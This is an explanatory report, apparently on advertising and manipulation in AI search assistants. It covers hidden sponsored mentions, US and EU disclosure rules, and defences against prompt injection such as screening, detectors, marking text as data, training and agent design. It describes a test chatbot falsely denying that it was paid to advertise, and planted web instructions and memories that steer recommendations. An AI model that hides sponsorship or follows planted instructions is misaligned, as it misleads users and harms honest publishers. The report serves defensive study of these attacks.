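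It is also easiest to tell which company is responsible when the ad is separate from the answer. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* let the company accept or reject any campaign at its sole discretion, and require advertisers to obey the law and respect other people's rights. If Tarnwell's ad falsely stated that Aldermere's filter leaks lead, Aldermere would know whom to sue for disparagement. If the same claim appeared in the assistant's answer, Tarnwell could say that it had paid for a mention and the model had invented the accusation.

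Highlighted Answers combine features of two columns, because Google labels them but places them inside the list of recommendations. A reader comparing five language apps has to notice that one of them is an ad. OpenAI has begun testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who has clicked on an ad start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*, September 2026). The user chooses to start this conversation, but it takes place within ChatGPT, and after several helpful replies some users may forget whose agent they are talking to.

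### Advertisements woven into replies

Researchers at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that puts paid mentions inside its answers. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested it on 179 people in the United States, telling them only that the study was about the chatbot's personality. They asked participants to use it for about 11 minutes in total, for writing tasks, planning things such as meals, and anything else they liked. Questionnaires took up much of the rest of the half-hour session.

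The system identified the topic of each conversation and built a profile of the user from what they had typed. It then picked a product at random from a list of ten for that topic, to imitate an advertising auction, and instructed the model to work the product into its reply. Some participants received no ads, some received unlabelled ads, and some received ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. About half the participants in each condition used GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5, so the six groups had only 28 to 31 people each.

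In the four groups shown ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". Others mistook the advertisers' links for references and thought the information came from credible sources. Users of a real assistant might make the same mistake with a planted link, since they are used to seeing citations there.

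The label did not solve this. About half of the participants who had it (29) never noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. About 18 people instead asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no.

The effect of the ads on trust depended on whether people knew about them. The GPT-4o version with unlabelled ads got the highest ratings of the six versions for credibility, helpfulness and relevance, ahead of the same model without ads. Labelling the ads lowered its ratings on every scale. When the researchers later raised the subject of advertising, participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive, and 22 said the ads had reduced their trust in the chatbot.

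With such small groups, the differences in ratings could partly be chance. The chatbot also advertised far more heavily than a commercial one probably would, averaging nearly eight mentions per conversation. Tang and colleagues point out that rarer ads might annoy people less but be even harder to spot. Both models are old, but the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that the problem persists with newer ones, since few participants could identify the books that GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries were promoting.

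The Michigan figures don't apply to ChatGPT's current advertisements, which appear in a separate box below the answer. People are probably much better at noticing a box with a picture and a price than a brand name in the middle of a paragraph. The study is a better guide to what would happen if a provider moved its ads into the text.

The study also shows a drawback of keeping ads separate from the model. Many participants dealt with the ads by talking to the chatbot, but ChatGPT can't normally answer questions about an ad because it isn't told which one the user has seen. OpenAI offers a menu option that shares the ad with the model, but the experience with the "Sponsored" link suggests that few people will find it.

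### Models that have orders to favour a sponsor

Even without an advertising system, an operator can have an assistant promote a sponsor by putting that preference in its standing instructions, as Salvi and colleagues did in the book experiment.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested how twelve models respond to instructions of this kind by repeating four experiments from an earlier study of sponsored recommendations. Its result for GPT-3.5 was within four percentage points of the earlier study's central estimate. A short user request for a table removed the preference for sponsors on every model, probably because a table makes the model list the same facts about every product, which keeps cheaper or better alternatives visible.

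This is encouraging, because it suggests the models had the relevant information and would use it when asked in the right way. But users have to know there is a reason to ask, and most of the Michigan participants would not have known. The paper also makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, which it considers the case that matters for policy. A table of prices and features helps someone choose between two sound water filters, but it is little use to someone who shouldn't buy the product at all.

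### Does a paid answer deceive the user?

If a user takes an assistant's answer as advice given for their benefit, but payment has changed the answer and the user cannot tell, the user has accepted a seller's promotion as impartial advice.

There is good evidence that people treat assistants as advisers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 57% of users had asked language models for information about products and services. In the Michigan experiment, two-thirds of participants generally trusted the chatbot. Anthropic says that people tell an assistant more about themselves than they would type into a search engine. In its example, a user mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant with nothing to sell would explore stress, habits and surroundings, while one that depends on advertisers would also have a reason to look for a chance to sell something.

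Defenders of advertising reply that users of a free service have accepted ads in exchange for it, as people have long done with radio and newspapers. Somebody has to pay for the computers, and in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) OpenAI says that ads help it keep the free and cheaper plans fast and reliable. For someone who can't afford a subscription, the realistic alternative may be a worse assistant or none.

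This is a strong argument for having advertisements but a weaker one for hidden ones, because users can agree to see ads without agreeing to let advertisers influence the advice. Newspaper readers, for example, know that companies pay for the space around the articles, but they would still object if Tarnwell had paid for the verdict in a review of water filters.

OpenAI's defence is strongest against the claim that payment changes the answer. If OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers as it describes, the deception argument fails for ChatGPT, however trusting its users are. No one appears to have published evidence that payment has changed ChatGPT's answers.

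Outsiders can't easily confirm the separation. The with-and-without comparison requires removing the suspected cause, in this case an advertiser's payment, and nobody outside OpenAI can do that. Comparing a free account with a paid one doesn't settle the question either. The plans may offer different models, and if they share one, it could favor advertisers in both accounts.

A tester could instead follow brands over time. Suppose ChatGPT recommends Tarnwell in 20 of 100 runs before the company starts advertising and in 30 of 100 afterwards. If similar brands that never advertised rose from 20 to 28 over the same months, at most about 2 of the 10 percentage points could come from the advertising. Even those 2 points might be due to chance or to new reviews that the campaign prompted. A convincing test would need many brands and the dates of their campaigns.

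Labels are meant to address the objection that users cannot tell when content is paid for. A clear label does this well on a separate advertisement. It is less useful on a reply that contains a paid mention, because even a user who sees the label doesn't learn what the answer would have been without the payment. *TourMart* (2026), a paper on AI travel agents that earn commission, makes this point about the short notices that companies attach to their assistants' messages. A message with such a notice still steers the traveller towards the hotel with the higher commission.

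The argument therefore works against an unlabelled paid mention but not against a labelled ad beside an answer that payment has not influenced. A Highlighted Answer falls between the two, and judging it fairly would require measuring how many people notice the label. A planted mention deceives the user in the same way as a secret paid one, but it usually deceives the provider too.

### Incentives over time

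Critics of advertising in assistants worry more about later ads than about the first ones. Anthropic argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company has built them into its revenue targets and product plans, and that boundaries that were once clear become blurred. It thinks that even ads kept separate from the assistant's answers would give a company a reason to prolong conversations, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so this argument serves its commercial interests. It has not ruled out changing its position, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it does.

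Before OpenAI sold any advertising, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer "I kind of hate ads". He also liked that people who paid for ChatGPT knew advertisers weren't influencing the answers, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising*. OpenAI has since started selling ads but has kept the principle that advertisers shouldn't influence the answers.

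OpenAI's own revenue goals will put pressure on this principle. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, which would require revenue to multiply by about 2.5 every year for four years. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. With that many users, revenue per user would have to rise from about 83 cents a year, at the $1 billion annual rate OpenAI announced in August, to about $83.

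More users, higher prices and more frequent ads could supply much of that growth without any change to the answers. But a favourable sentence from the assistant is probably worth far more to an advertiser than a box underneath the answer. In the book experiment, far more people chose a sponsored title when the assistant actively persuaded them than when it put the title at the top of its list. Advertisers may therefore be willing to pay most for the format that OpenAI has ruled out.

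Ads appear to be moving closer to the conversation, though there is no sign that a provider has broken a promise. OpenAI wrote in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, and began testing Sponsored Agents the following month. Google already placed ads above, below and within its overviews, and is now testing them in lists of recommendations.

Researchers are also working on how to put advertisements into an assistant's replies. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* looks for a method that approximately maximises "social welfare", which it defines as the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform. It also aims for ads that fit the conversation and disrupt it less. But this definition leaves out the user's benefit, so a system built on it could count a purchase that is bad for the user as a success.

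OpenAI responds to such worries by saying that it depends on being trusted. It lists trust ahead of revenue among its principles, and reported in March 2026 that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. These findings are reassuring about labelled ads below the answer, although the figures are the company's own. The same measures might well not detect a move to paid mentions, since the chatbot with hidden advertising in the Michigan study got better ratings than the one with none.

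A company wouldn't detect this steering from its sales figures either. Companies often give two groups of users different versions of a product to see which sells more. *TourMart* points out that this test can't distinguish a message that helped the traveller find a better hotel from one that persuaded the traveller to book a worse hotel with a higher commission, because both produce a booking. A company that adopts whatever sells more could gradually come to steer its users without anyone having decided to.

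The drift is not inevitable. If the account of Perplexity's withdrawal is accurate, at least one company has tried advertising and concluded that it damaged users' trust too much. Competition could likewise deter other companies if users can find out which assistants let payment influence their answers. Whether they can depends partly on what the law requires providers to disclose.

### Disclosure rules in the United States

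The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, polices advertising under the general ban on deceptive practices in section 5 of the FTC Act. Its 2015 policy statement covers native advertising, which looks like the material around it. Under that statement, an advertisement can be deceptive because it misleads people about who is behind it, even if its claims about the product are true. Disclosures must be clear and prominent enough for ordinary consumers to notice and understand. A link that half its readers overlook, as in the Michigan experiment, would probably not meet that standard.

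In letters sent in 2002 and 2013, the FTC also told search engines to make paid results clearly distinguishable from natural ones. The 2013 letter extended this guidance to whatever form search might take in the future. For example, if someone asks a voice service to find a restaurant, the service should disclose any paid result aloud. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff applied the same idea to generative AI, writing that people should know when a commercial relationship is steering an answer towards a product.

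A sentence that praises Tarnwell's filter because Tarnwell paid the provider fits this reasoning closely. But the guidance is not binding, so the FTC would still have to show that the particular answer was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Tang and colleagues call for the FTC's guidelines to include extra protections for people who encounter chatbot advertising, and for a ban on using language models to make subtle suggestions on behalf of a paying sponsor.

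The guidance for search engines doesn't fit a planted mention well, because the provider hasn't sold anything and may not know the sentence exists. But the general ban on deception also applies to Tarnwell. The FTC could argue that Tarnwell misled people about the source of its advertising by disguising it as the assistant's advice. The FTC would first have to find the sentence and trace it to Tarnwell.

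### Disclosure rules in the European Union

OpenAI has decided to expand ChatGPT's ads to 31 European markets, according to IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, so European rules now matter more to this question. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator does not have to prove that they affected anyone's decision. Since May 2022, the list has included providing search results without clearly disclosing any paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking.

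The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them. Naming Tarnwell first could therefore count as ranking it higher, and giving it three sentences and every other brand one perhaps could too. Payment can also be indirect. The EU law that added the ban gives the example of a higher commission, which would cover a travel assistant that favours the hotels paying it the highest commissions.

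It is unclear whether an AI answer consists of "search results" in response to a consumer's search query. The description fits quite well when an assistant searches the web and lists five water filters, but badly when it slips a brand into a document the user asked it to write. This happened to one Michigan participant, whose assistant added a passage about using the design service Canva to a cover letter. The directive's general rules against hiding commercial intent could still apply there, but a regulator would have to show that the omission was likely to affect a purchase or a similar decision. The ban on undisclosed paid ranking doesn't cover a planted mention, because Tarnwell hasn't paid the provider for its place.

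The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation for online intermediaries, requires more detailed disclosure. An online platform must clearly label each advertisement when it appears, identify the company behind it and whoever paid for it, and explain the main reasons this user is seeing it. The act defines an advertisement as information that a platform is paid to promote. A sentence in an assistant's answer could meet that definition, as a banner does, if the provider was paid to include it. A sentence planted in a search result could not, because the provider isn't paid to promote it.

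These duties apply only to "online platforms", which store information for their users and spread it to the public. An assistant that answers one person in private may not qualify. Search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Google Search, have a separate duty to keep a public archive of the ads they show. The archive must include each ad's content and the name of whoever paid for it.

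Such an archive works well for an advertisement that thousands of people see in the same form. It would be harder to apply to Highlighted Answers if Google offered them in the EU, because Gemini could write a different explanation of the product for each person. A record of the advertiser's material would then omit the sentences most likely to have persuaded the user.

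## What defences can and cannot do

Disclosure rules do little about planted instructions, so providers need defences that don't depend on knowing which pages contain them. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Screening results before the model reads them

A screening program scores each search result and withholds the suspicious ones, so that a planted instruction never enters the model's input. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, tested this in November 2026. Their program measures a page's relevance to the query (*r*), its signs of search spam (*a*) and its resemblance to an instruction (*i*). It then combines them into a risk score:

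*s* = σ(*b* + β₁*r* + β₂*a* + β₃*i* + β₄*ar* + β₅*ir*)

The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, and the program learns *b* and the β values from examples. The last two terms let relevance change how much the other signals count. If *s* exceeds a threshold, the program withholds the page and moves the next one up, so the model can still receive ten pages.

The researchers chose a threshold that wrongly withheld just under 0.5% of honest results in a calibration set. They then ran 300 new queries about scientific claims, using three search methods and four kinds of manipulated page.

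| Search method | Manipulated page reached the model, no screening | With screening | Honest results wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| Matching by related meaning | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |
| Both combined | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |

Screening hardly changed the ranking of honest pages. Using only the instruction signal let through 42% of the manipulated pages on average, while using only the spam signal let through 14% but did far more damage to honest rankings. These versions had different error rates, so the comparison is rough.

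Screening reduced the number of manipulated pages that reached the model, but it was not shown to reduce the number of answers that changed. In a follow-up with 104 manipulated cases, the researchers confirmed no case in which either of two small models followed a planted instruction, even without screening, so the follow-up could not show whether screening makes these attacks less successful. The researchers had also used all four kinds of page while developing the program, and the collection consisted of scientific abstracts rather than shopping sites.

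An error rate of 0.6% could still be serious for one publisher. Suppose searches return 10,000 honest results, 100 of them from the magazine *Household Bench*, and the program wrongly withholds 60. If the errors fall evenly, the magazine would lose about one appearance. If the program flags something about the magazine's pages, all 60 could come from the magazine, and it would disappear from most of the searches that had returned it. Because the overall error rate would be the same in both cases, Zhou and colleagues recommend monitoring individual sources.

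### How well detectors transfer

Many companies use a ready-made detector, a small model that classifies text as harmless or injected. Liu (2026) compared fifteen of them on three benchmarks in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. AgentDojo and τ-bench contain the kind of text that software tools return to an agent, while BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming questions. The table shows results for four detectors. The first column is for each detector's normal setting, and the others are for a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text.

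| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo text flagged | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, and Liu concludes that detectors work on text that is similar in form to their training examples. A search provider would therefore have to test a detector on the provider's own search results. Liu used fixed attacks, so a detector would catch a manipulator who adapts to it at the reported rates at most.

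False alarms add up when an assistant reads many pages. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest pages and the errors are independent, an assistant that draws on 20 honest pages to answer a question has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of losing at least one.

Injections are also rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about 8 web pages per million. In a million pages, a detector that caught 82% of injections and wrongly flagged 1% of honest pages would flag six or seven injected pages and about 10,000 honest ones. Even if injections were 100 times as common in search results, the detector would flag about 15 honest pages for every injected one. A provider can reduce the damage from false alarms by removing only the suspicious passage instead of the whole page, if it can find the passage reliably.

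Honest writing on some subjects is particularly likely to be wrongly flagged. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a detector that scored above 0.98 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, but still wrongly flagged about a third of a collection of harmless texts on security-related subjects. Extra training on harmless examples nearly eliminated these errors for similar texts, but many remained for texts from other sources. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult material, so a third isn't an estimate for ordinary pages. But a *Household Bench* investigation into how manufacturers manipulate AI assistants would be the same kind of difficult text.

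Retraining a detector on the attacks it missed can help it stop more attacks, but it can also cause many more false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), retraining cut the success rate of attacks on two web agents from 91.5% and 87.0% to zero. The false alarm rate on harmless notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other.

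A detector that reads only the text may not have enough information to classify it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test of two detectors on 8,400 business emails, in matched pairs that differed by one clause, with one version neutral and the other claiming authority for a request. Given a random email of each kind, one detector would have scored the email claiming authority higher 43% of the time and the other 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether such a claim is legitimate depends on who sent the email and what the user wants, and neither detector had that information.

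OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that once an attack resembles ordinary persuasion, detecting it becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### Marking outside text as data

A provider can instead pass a page to the model but mark it as outside text, as OpenAI advises operators to do with untrusted material. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) classes this as a text-level defence, meaning one that doesn't change the model. Spotlighting, a well-known version, alters how outside text is presented to the model.

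*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that marking retrieved text reduces the risk without removing it, because the marked text still shares a context window with the real instructions. Separating the text completely would be safer but would make it harder to combine information from several sources, as an assistant must do when comparing water filters.

Marking removes no pages, so it should lose less legitimate content than screening. The follow-up by Zhou and colleagues provides a small check. They asked two models 90 questions using clean search results, with and without a label in the prompt describing the retrieved text as untrusted. With the label, one model's correct answers fell from 36 to 34, which could easily be chance, and the other's stayed at 47. The test couldn't measure any benefit from the label, because neither model had followed a planted instruction without it.

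Marking also can't help with false evidence, such as Tarnwell's invented laboratory report, which really is data.

### Training models to rank instructions

Markers and labels work better if the model has learned what they mean. Developers can train a model on conflicts between a user's request and an instruction in a document, so that it learns to follow the user. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. An automated system generated injections in realistic scenarios, and the developers trained Gemini to ignore them and complete the original task. When a new attack succeeded, they added it to the training.

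In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that this kind of training has made attacks less successful without making Gemini less efficient at routine work. Google tests improvements to its defences by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the new defence. That is the right comparison, but Gavish gives no success rates.

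The best evidence about search assistants is indirect. Hidden commands succeeded in only 0.3% of cases in the SearchGEO experiment, which suggests that training of this kind has worked well against them. But the experiment didn't compare trained and untrained versions of the same model, so it can't show how much of the resistance came from training.

The training may also work less well against attacks with a different goal. The Gemini scenarios that SecurityWeek describes involved stealing sensitive information. A planted request for a recommendation is harder to recognise, because it fits the user's question. Training that made a model too suspicious could cause it to leave out legitimate instructions, such as Aldermere's advice to flush a new cartridge. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in product searches.

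### The components that carry persuasion

*HOW LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts inside models that manipulation affects. It tested four families of open models on two multiple-choice tasks. In one, a model answered factual questions after reading an argument for a wrong answer. In the other, it chose the best of four retrieved documents for a query, one of which contained an added instruction to choose that document.

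The researchers first ran each model on a clean prompt and on a manipulated one. They then repeated the manipulated run, replacing the output of one component with its output from the clean run. For a component *c*, they measured

*R*(*c*) = average of [*p*(original choice, with *c* replaced) − *p*(original choice, manipulated)],

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the choice it made on the clean prompt. A large *R*(*c*) means that restoring this component alone undoes much of the manipulation.

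A few attention heads in the middle of each network had a large effect, while most components had almost none. An attention head determines which parts of the input the model draws on at a given step, and these heads mostly copied whichever option they attended to. For the main such head in Llama 3, restoring only its original attention pattern raised the probability of the correct factual answer by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output. The manipulation had therefore mainly redirected the model's attention to a different option.

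Sun and colleagues then trained a small correction to these heads and left the rest of the model unchanged. In the document task, the corrected models chose the promoted document less often, by 29 to 47 percentage points depending on the model. But they kept only 68% to 82% of their original choices on clean prompts. On factual questions, they kept about 95% to 96%.

So the correction changed between 18% and 32% of document choices when nothing had been manipulated, which is a serious drawback if the new choices were worse. They may not all have been worse, because several documents can be equally good and the researchers judged each choice against the model's own earlier one. In the water-filter example, the correction might make an assistant less likely to favour Tarnwell but also cause it to choose the forum thread over *Household Bench* when nobody had manipulated anything.

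The same kind of component mattered for false arguments and for planted instructions, so one correction might eventually help with both. This remains speculative because the models had to choose one of four fixed options, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same components control a freely written answer.

### Limiting what an agent may do

Because a model will occasionally be fooled, some defences limit the consequences. OpenAI says an attack needs a "source", which is a way to influence the model, and a "sink", which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. If a web page leads ChatGPT to send private information to another company, a safeguard called Safe Url is designed to detect the transfer and either block it or ask the user to confirm it. A shop can similarly limit the refunds its customer-service agent can give, however convincing a customer's story is.

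This strategy doesn't work against a biased recommendation. An assistant that tells the user to buy Tarnwell's filter has answered the user's question about water filters without sending private data or spending money. The answer is the sink, so blocking it would remove the service. A limit on payments would still help if the assistant could place the order.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes stricter ways to limit an agent. In one, the agent writes a complete plan before it reads any outside text. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to a manager, it plans to read the calendar and then email the manager. An instruction in a calendar entry can't add a step to the plan, but it can change what the email says.

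CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses a related design in which the agent writes its plan as a computer program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that this design has the same gap, because the program runs as intended but its text may be wrong. For a question about water filters, the plan might be to search, read and recommend. An assistant could follow it exactly and still recommend Tarnwell because of the planted sentence.

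*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that a research agent can't fix its whole plan in advance, because it decides what to look up next from what it has just read. One compromise is to keep follow-up searches close to the user's original question. In a test on ten questions, this reduced the infection rate, a measure of how far planted documents steered the research, from 38.5% to 18.3%. It can also block legitimate searches, for example when a question about filters should lead to one about the pipes in the user's house.

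### The product-recommender case

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine an assistant that only recommends products. A customer names a category, such as toasters, and the assistant summarises reviews from an online store. It can't buy anything or use other tools, but a reviewer might still plant text that promotes one product or discredits another. The researchers therefore compare three designs.

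The simplest design gives the model all the raw reviews at once and is considered highly vulnerable. The second design makes the model quote a review for every advantage and disadvantage. A customer can then check the quotations, but this takes effort, and the quotations may not explain why the assistant passed over another product. They could support everything in a recommendation of Tarnwell without revealing anything about the missing magazine.

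In the third design, a separate copy of the model reads each review and records only a fixed set of facts, such as whether the reviewer found the product easy to use. A second step combines the records and ranks the products. The records have no field for an instruction to disparage a competitor, so a review can affect only the product it is about. A dishonest reviewer can still give that product full marks, as in an ordinary fake review.

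The paper argues for this design but doesn't test it. To see why it could help, suppose each of ten pages votes for one filter and Aldermere leads Tarnwell by *m* votes. Changing one page can reduce the lead by at most two, by moving a vote from Aldermere to Tarnwell. Aldermere stays ahead if the number of altered pages *k* satisfies 2*k* < *m*. At 7 to 3, one altered page could narrow the vote to 6 to 4, and two could produce a tie. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes RobustRAG, a method based on a similar principle that offers a formal guarantee as long as the number of bad passages stays below a limit. The guarantee doesn't cover research in which one round of results determines the next search.

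Equal votes would be a serious problem in the water-filter example because *Household Bench*, the only source that measured lead, would count no more than a forum post about leaks. Fixed categories would also leave out information that nobody thought to ask for, such as a warning that a filter works badly with hard water.

Separation also removes honest criticism of other sources. The rule that stops Tarnwell from discrediting *Household Bench* would also stop a fact-checker from warning about Tarnwell's invented laboratory report. Separation works better for customer reviews, which normally concern one product, than for web pages that compare products or evaluate other publications. A search assistant could make an exception for comparisons and fact-checks, but it would then have to decide which pages qualify.

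### Checking the answer

A second model can check the draft answer, or the material behind it, before the user sees the answer. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested this in medical systems, using a checker that compared injected text with observations about the patient. When a system had followed the attacker, the checker judged the injected text unsupported in 84.5% of cases for one system and 84.0% for another. In those cases, the systems had the information they needed to reject the text but hadn't used it.

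A medical checker can rely on a patient's recorded symptoms, but a shopping assistant usually has only web pages as evidence about the filter. If a false lead figure comes from Tarnwell's page, checking it against that page will confirm it. *Security of Deep Research Agents* raises this problem for citation checking in general, since a claim can agree with a source that is wrong.

Asking the model to verify its own evidence has produced weak results. The survey cites Bi and colleagues' tests of ten search agents, in which agents given such prompts checked more but rarely corrected claims they had already accepted.

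Omission needs a different check, because a reviewer that sees only the finished answer can't know that the search returned *Household Bench*. The reviewer would need the full list of retrieved pages and would have to examine why the answer didn't use the only page with independent measurements. A provider could also run the with-and-without comparison automatically, leaving out one page at a time. With ten pages, this requires at least eleven answers instead of one, and more to allow for random variation. A large change in the answer would identify an influential page, but that page might be influential because it is the best source.

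### Viewing and deleting memories

Deleting a planted memory is the most direct remedy, because the assistant can no longer load it in later conversations. A user can remove the note about Tarnwell and keep the one about liking short answers. Deleting every memory would be quicker but would also lose real preferences.

But users have to suspect a problem first, and there seem to be no published measurements of how many people inspect their assistant's saved memories or how often they recognise a planted one. Planted memories would be easier to recognise if the assistant recorded where each memory came from and asked the user before saving one that originated from a link. Asking would interrupt people who want the assistant to remember a site, but one question seems a minor interruption when a planted memory may affect answers for months.

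### When suspicion falls on honest sources

Each of these defences can wrongly reject something useful, and an assistant made suspicious enough may avoid honest sources without being told to. In the SearchGEO experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the best record against manipulation, also rejected legitimate add-ons for an AI agent. For the publisher, the effect could be the same as source blocking, even though nobody intended it.

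Little-known websites are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged as malicious because a model has less prior information about them. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested for this problem in a defence for phishing detectors, which identify websites that try to steal passwords. The researchers ran the defended models on 250 legitimate sites from the bottom tenth of a list of one million popular domains. They concluded that the defence was practical mainly for stronger models, which were better at distinguishing malicious instructions from harmless oddities.

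The same test would suit search assistants. A developer could collect small but reliable publications and measure how often the assistant cites, omits or warns about each one, with the defence on and off. If a defence cuts planted recommendations from 10% to 2% but raises the omission of small publishers from 5% to 20%, reporting only the first result would be misleading. *Security of Deep Research Agents* also recommends that researchers report how well an agent performs when nobody is attacking it. Of the 34 studies in the survey, only 14 evaluated any defence.

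### Noticing that a source is missing

Someone who suspects that an assistant has suppressed *Household Bench* would first want to know whether the assistant read it. A list of sources read but not used would show this, and several companies provide part of one. OpenAI gives software developers a list of every web address consulted, which they can compare with the citations. xAI gives them a list of the sources Grok encountered during a search.

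Ordinary users get less information about which pages an assistant has read. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the Sources panel contains cited sources and "other relevant links", but this doesn't guarantee that it lists every page. The panel may also be getting harder to find. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that the button had sometimes moved into a menu of other actions. For longer research, Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* describes a "Sites browsed" list that users can open while Gemini is working.

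None of these lists, as described, shows why a source didn't affect the answer. They also can't include a source that the operator excluded before the search. OpenAI lets developers block up to 100 web domains or restrict a search to as many as 100. If a shop blocked a magazine that had criticised its products, the magazine would be missing from the list of pages consulted. Users would have to see the filter as well as the list to know that the magazine had been excluded.

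A publisher's server normally records when a program opens a page, so repeated visits from an assistant that never cites the magazine give the publisher a reason to investigate. A lack of visits is less informative, because OpenAI's search tool can also use stored copies without contacting the site.

Repeating a query can show whether an assistant is omitting a source persistently or by chance. Suppose an assistant normally cites *Household Bench* in 40% of its answers about water filters. If the answers are independent, the chance that five in a row omit it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the chance that ten do is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Ten omissions in a row would be good evidence that something had changed, though the cause might be a new paywall or a better competing article.

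The usual rate has to come from earlier tests, and a few runs aren't enough to establish it. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a small developer project, recorded between 0 and 20 citations per answer from an older OpenAI search model. It also found that the model's statements about how many sources it had used were unreliable, so it is better to check an actual list than to ask the assistant. When a result looks wrong, OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to search again with a particular source, which helps if the user already knows about the magazine.

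An outside auditor with access to the stored search results could go further by removing one passage or switching off one filter and running the question again. Google already makes such comparisons internally when it tests defences for Workspace. No provider appears to offer independent audits of which sources its assistant leaves out. Researchers can approximate such an audit with saved copies of web pages, but they can't reproduce a commercial assistant's search rankings, hidden instructions or stored memories. A publisher that suspects an assistant is suppressing its pages therefore has to work mainly from the assistant's answers.
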